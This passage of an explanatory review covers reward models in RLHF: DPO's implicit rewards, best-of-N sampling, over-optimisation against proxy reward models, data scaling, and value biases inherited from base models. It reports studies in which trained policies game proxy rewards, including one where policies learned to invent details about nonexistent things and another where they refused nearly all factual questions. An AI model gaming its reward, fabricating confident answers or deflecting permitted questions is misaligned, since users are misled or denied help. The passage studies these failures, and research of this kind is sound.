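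The correct labels in these tests came from the benchmarks, not from the users themselves. People may disagree about whether a joke belongs in a farewell message to a colleague, so a single threshold might work well on average and still give some users more personalisation than they want.

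## Experiments in which a predicted preference becomes a training target

A wrong prediction of what someone will like usually results in one poor response. When a developer trains a policy on a reward model's predictions, the same mistake can affect every response the policy writes, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

### The RLHF objective and best-of-N

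Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the last stage of RLHF, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the starting model. A response's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the new policy generates, and the constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

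Suppose β is 0.1 and a response with a score of 2 has become 20 times as likely as it was. Its log-ratio is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the response contributes 1.7. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also makes the policy less likely to give one high-scoring answer every time.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method well known. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company collected human comparisons of its models' outputs, mostly for prompts that customers had submitted, and used those comparisons to fine-tune GPT-3. OpenAI's raters judged that the new models wrote more appropriate responses and followed explicit constraints more reliably.

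Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy. It takes extra compute on every request, because the model has to write N responses for each one it returns. The KL divergence of its outputs from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 4.5 for 256. Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 to this bound.

### A policy that is its own reward model

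As the section on scores explained, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of a constant times its score. That constant is 1/β. If π₀ is the starting model and π the ideal policy, then

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would mean scoring every possible response, so developers can't use the formula directly.

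Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the score instead of the policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B)))

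Suppose β is 0.1, the log-ratio of A is +2 and the log-ratio of B is −3. The difference is 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 62%. Even with this fairly mild prediction, the policy is about 7 times as likely as the starting model to write A, and a twentieth as likely to write B. The change to each token is small in a long response, since a log-ratio of 2 over 200 tokens requires each token to become only 1% more likely on average.

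Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by minimising the usual loss on these predictions. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. As with a reward model, the step is larger when the prediction was further off. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO removes much of the distinction between predicting preferences and training on them. A researcher can take two responses that a DPO-trained model has never seen, calculate their log-ratios and check whether the higher one belongs to the response a rater chose. Used this way, the model is an ordinary predictor whose accuracy can be measured, although the 2023 review's code book would put it under "train". Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy can represent any set of scores that the Bradley–Terry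 model allows, apart from the part that depends only on the prompt. The two tasks still have different measures of success, and a model that accurately predicts a rater's choices between given responses may still write responses that people don't like.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

Researchers call the log-ratio score an implicit reward, and the score from a reward model's separate output layer an explicit reward. In theory the two can represent the same preferences, but in practice the implicit reward predicts new choices somewhat less well. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that both fitted the training data about equally well. In five tests on data that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

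An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct solutions without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The puzzle was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route itself. This is evidence against the explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

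Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit model's dependence on exact wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both reached 100% accuracy on these replies. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

A reversal like this can happen because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Training a policy to write "I agree" can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including those in "that's my view too". Making one disagreeing reply less likely can also raise the probability of other ways of disagreeing. By contrast, an explicit reward model scores the hidden state, which is often similar for texts with similar meanings, so training that raises the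 score of one text tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases too.

The persona replies were a deliberately extreme case, with only four chosen and four rejected wordings. In more realistic tests with six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, explicit models also lost accuracy on paraphrases and translations, but implicit models were more often the less accurate of the two. When Razin and colleagues changed the subject instead of the wording, for example from general chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. A developer who uses a DPO-trained model to label new comparisons should therefore worry most about familiar requests whose responses are worded differently from those in the training data.

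### Over-optimisation against a proxy

Accuracy tests evaluate a reward model on responses selected in advance, but training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring responses it can write, including those the reward model overrates most. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising while the responses get worse by the standard the scores were meant to predict.

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

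The proxies' scores kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a is how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-N would reach its highest gold score, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. It would lose all its gains only at a KL divergence of 25, which would take almost 200 billion responses. With these numbers, a developer who draws too many samples loses some of the improvement but is unlikely to end up below the starting point.

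Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They were less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Reinforcement learning had to drift much further from the starting model than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

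Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving beyond the texts on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

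### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold reward model always gives the same response the same score. People get tired and label less consistently, and their labels may not reflect what they want. A rater can prefer a response that only looks correct, and a gold model trained on such choices will give high scores to responses with the same mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second kind of over-optimisation.

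The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both came from the GPT-3 family in this experiment. A policy could exploit a shared weakness without lowering the gold score, and the score would then peak after people had begun to dislike the responses. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update because it used users' approval both as part of the training signal and to check the resulting model.

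Even so, the basic pattern has also appeared with other gold standards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a gold model trained on human preferences and found that the gold score of best-of-N responses eventually fell as N grew. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by having each select from up to 405 responses from small Gemma models. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model scored those selections lowest.

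Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A simpler curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

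Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks, are easier to inspect than a reward model's weights, but a policy can still learn to satisfy them without giving better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that in one experiment with medical questions, the proxy score rose to 72%, while the gold score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined. In a parallel experiment on science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

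### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine each response as a random draw from a normal curve of quality. The expected quality of the best of n draws grows roughly with the square root of ln n. Since M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, the improvement they can support grows no faster than about √(ln M). A limit on drift imposes a second ceiling. If σ is the spread of quality, K the permitted KL divergence and p the chance that a given response would suit a new prompt, then

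improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's best gold score for any N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The researchers could statistically distinguish the √(ln M) and ln M curves only with the larger proxies.

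Returns to data therefore diminish very quickly. Five hundred times as many comparisons raised √(ln M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests that a developer with ten times as many comparisons could safely optimise for about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Because the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together, the value of one can't be separated from that of the other. The experiments chose or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, without training a policy by reinforcement learning, and used no human labels.

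### Reward model accuracy and the resulting policy

Developers would like to pick a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate. This seems to work for best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models' benchmark scores with their results on practical tasks and found that the scores strongly predicted best-of-N performance.

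The link is weaker for trained policies. In a synthetic experiment, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The way the researchers measured accuracy also affected how well it predicted policy performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily lead to better policies.

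A reward model can have high accuracy on pairs of responses and still make rare, large errors. Suppose it ranks responses perfectly except that it gives a very high score to 1% of them, all bad. About 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy would be at least 98%. But a set of 256 responses would contain at least one 92% of the time, and best-of-256 would then return a bad response. Reinforcement learning can do worse, since it makes the overrated kind of response more common.

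Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model might order a policy's responses perfectly but score them all within 0.02 of each other. With β at 0.1, ideal training would then increase the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's by a factor of only about 1.2, so the policy would barely improve. A less accurate model with wider gaps could improve the policy more. *RewardBench 2* cites evidence that the variance of a reward model's scores for a policy's own responses affects the results of RLHF. Lowering β would help if the gaps were equally small for every prompt, but a setting that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

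The pairs used to test a reward model may not resemble what the policy writes. *RewardBench 2* found that the outcome of RLHF depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. A reward model could rank other models' responses well and still be unreliable on responses from the policy it is used to train.

### Two equally accurate reward models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one proxy from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model on labels from two larger gold models. They matched the proxies so that each was right on 79.8% of held-out pairs, then used each proxy to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy of 1 billion to 2 billion parameters.

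The researchers tested what the policies had learned by asking them 300 factual questions. They also asked about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, where an honest answer would be that the thing doesn't exist or that the policy is unsure.

| Policy | Trained against | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
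|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No proxy | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | No proxy | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could distinguish true claims from false ones. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy came to give higher scores to deflection, so policies trained against it mostly stopped answering and typically explained how the user could look up the answer.

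Both proxies also failed to penalise a policy for going along with a user's wrong suggestion, but this behaviour hardly changed in training. Training thus seems to make wrong responses more common when the reward model scores them higher than right ones, and to leave them about as common when the two score about the same. Held-out accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not which of these errors it makes.

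The experiment shows that training with two equally accurate reward models can produce opposite habits. But it used only one trained proxy from each family, and the Qwen proxy needed 3,000 comparisons to reach that accuracy, while the Llama proxy needed 20,000. The contrast could come from these particular proxies or their different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that Qwen reward models generally encourage invention.

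Much of this was not visible in the average gold scores, which rose, levelled off, and fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from their peak. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy scores had no matching gain in gold scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a collapse to the KL penalty, and the gold score fell further in a trial with a weaker penalty. A developer who looked only at the average would see the policy improve and then stop improving, even if it now refused to answer nearly every factual question.

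More preference data reduced the problem. With best-of-64, the share of the proxy gain with no matching gold gain fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. Policies didn't exploit reward models from their own family more than other reward models, even though reward models scored their own family's responses 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other families' reward models did. This seems to conflict with *RewardBench 2*. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained every proxy on equal shares of responses from each family, whereas most reward models are trained on more text from some models than from others.

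### Values inherited from the base model

The comparisons in a preference dataset don't cover most of the questions a reward model might have to judge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the language model on which a reward model is built shapes its judgments on the remaining questions. They examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

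The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score possible one-word answers. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To measure values from the scores, they ranked the words and used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words related to agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

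When words were ranked as the best thing, Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. For two normally distributed groups that far apart, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one about 62% of the time.

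The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring words. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. An earlier study compared two reward models from one developer that were trained on the same comparisons. The top-scoring words were versions of "Love" for the model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

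A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction when the models were asked for the worst thing, so the models may have been responding to the words themselves.

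### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Before they were trained as reward models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already showed the same contrast between agency and communion in the probabilities they assigned to these words. The contrast appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the base models, which were trained only to continue text.

Christian and colleagues also used the formula behind DPO to compare the two families. Any two models can serve as the starting model and the trained policy, so the log-ratio between them is an implicit reward, meaning the preference that would have turned one into the other. Raw log-ratios can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the result is 0.35 ×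 ln 6, or about 0.63. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log-ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

On this measure, the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma models (2 billion to 27 billion parameters) with Llama models (1 billion to 70 billion). The gap generally grew with model size.

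To test whether preference data removes the gap, the researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

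That amount wasn't enough for every model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write and may also preserve its values, so the amount of data they used can't be fairly compared with the amounts in the other experiments.

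One-word answers to an unusual question are a narrow test. Few users ask a model to name the greatest thing ever, and a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" might not favour advice to leave home over advice to stay near family. Earlier work found similar preferences in answers of a few tokens, but that is only preliminary evidence about ordinary responses. The measurements of values during training also used only one version of the question.

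These reward models belong to all three groups in the 2023 review. Each is a predictor trained on people's choices, has a worldview that researchers can measure with questions, and provides the training signal for other models. Accuracy on held-out pairs would reveal little about that worldview, because few pairs depend on a choice between independence and closeness. All ten models were among the leaders on the original RewardBench, but they differed in what they ranked highest.

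In RLHF, a base model's values can enter through both the policy's starting point and the reward model. A developer who trains a Llama policy with a Gemma-based reward model combines the raters' choices with tendencies from both base models. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point but doesn't correct tendencies in the reward model. Christian and colleagues didn't train policies on the reward models they studied, so it is still unknown how much of the difference between those models would reach users. Researchers could find out by training copies of one policy against Llama- and Gemma-based reward models of equal accuracy, then comparing the copies' advice when independence and closeness conflict.
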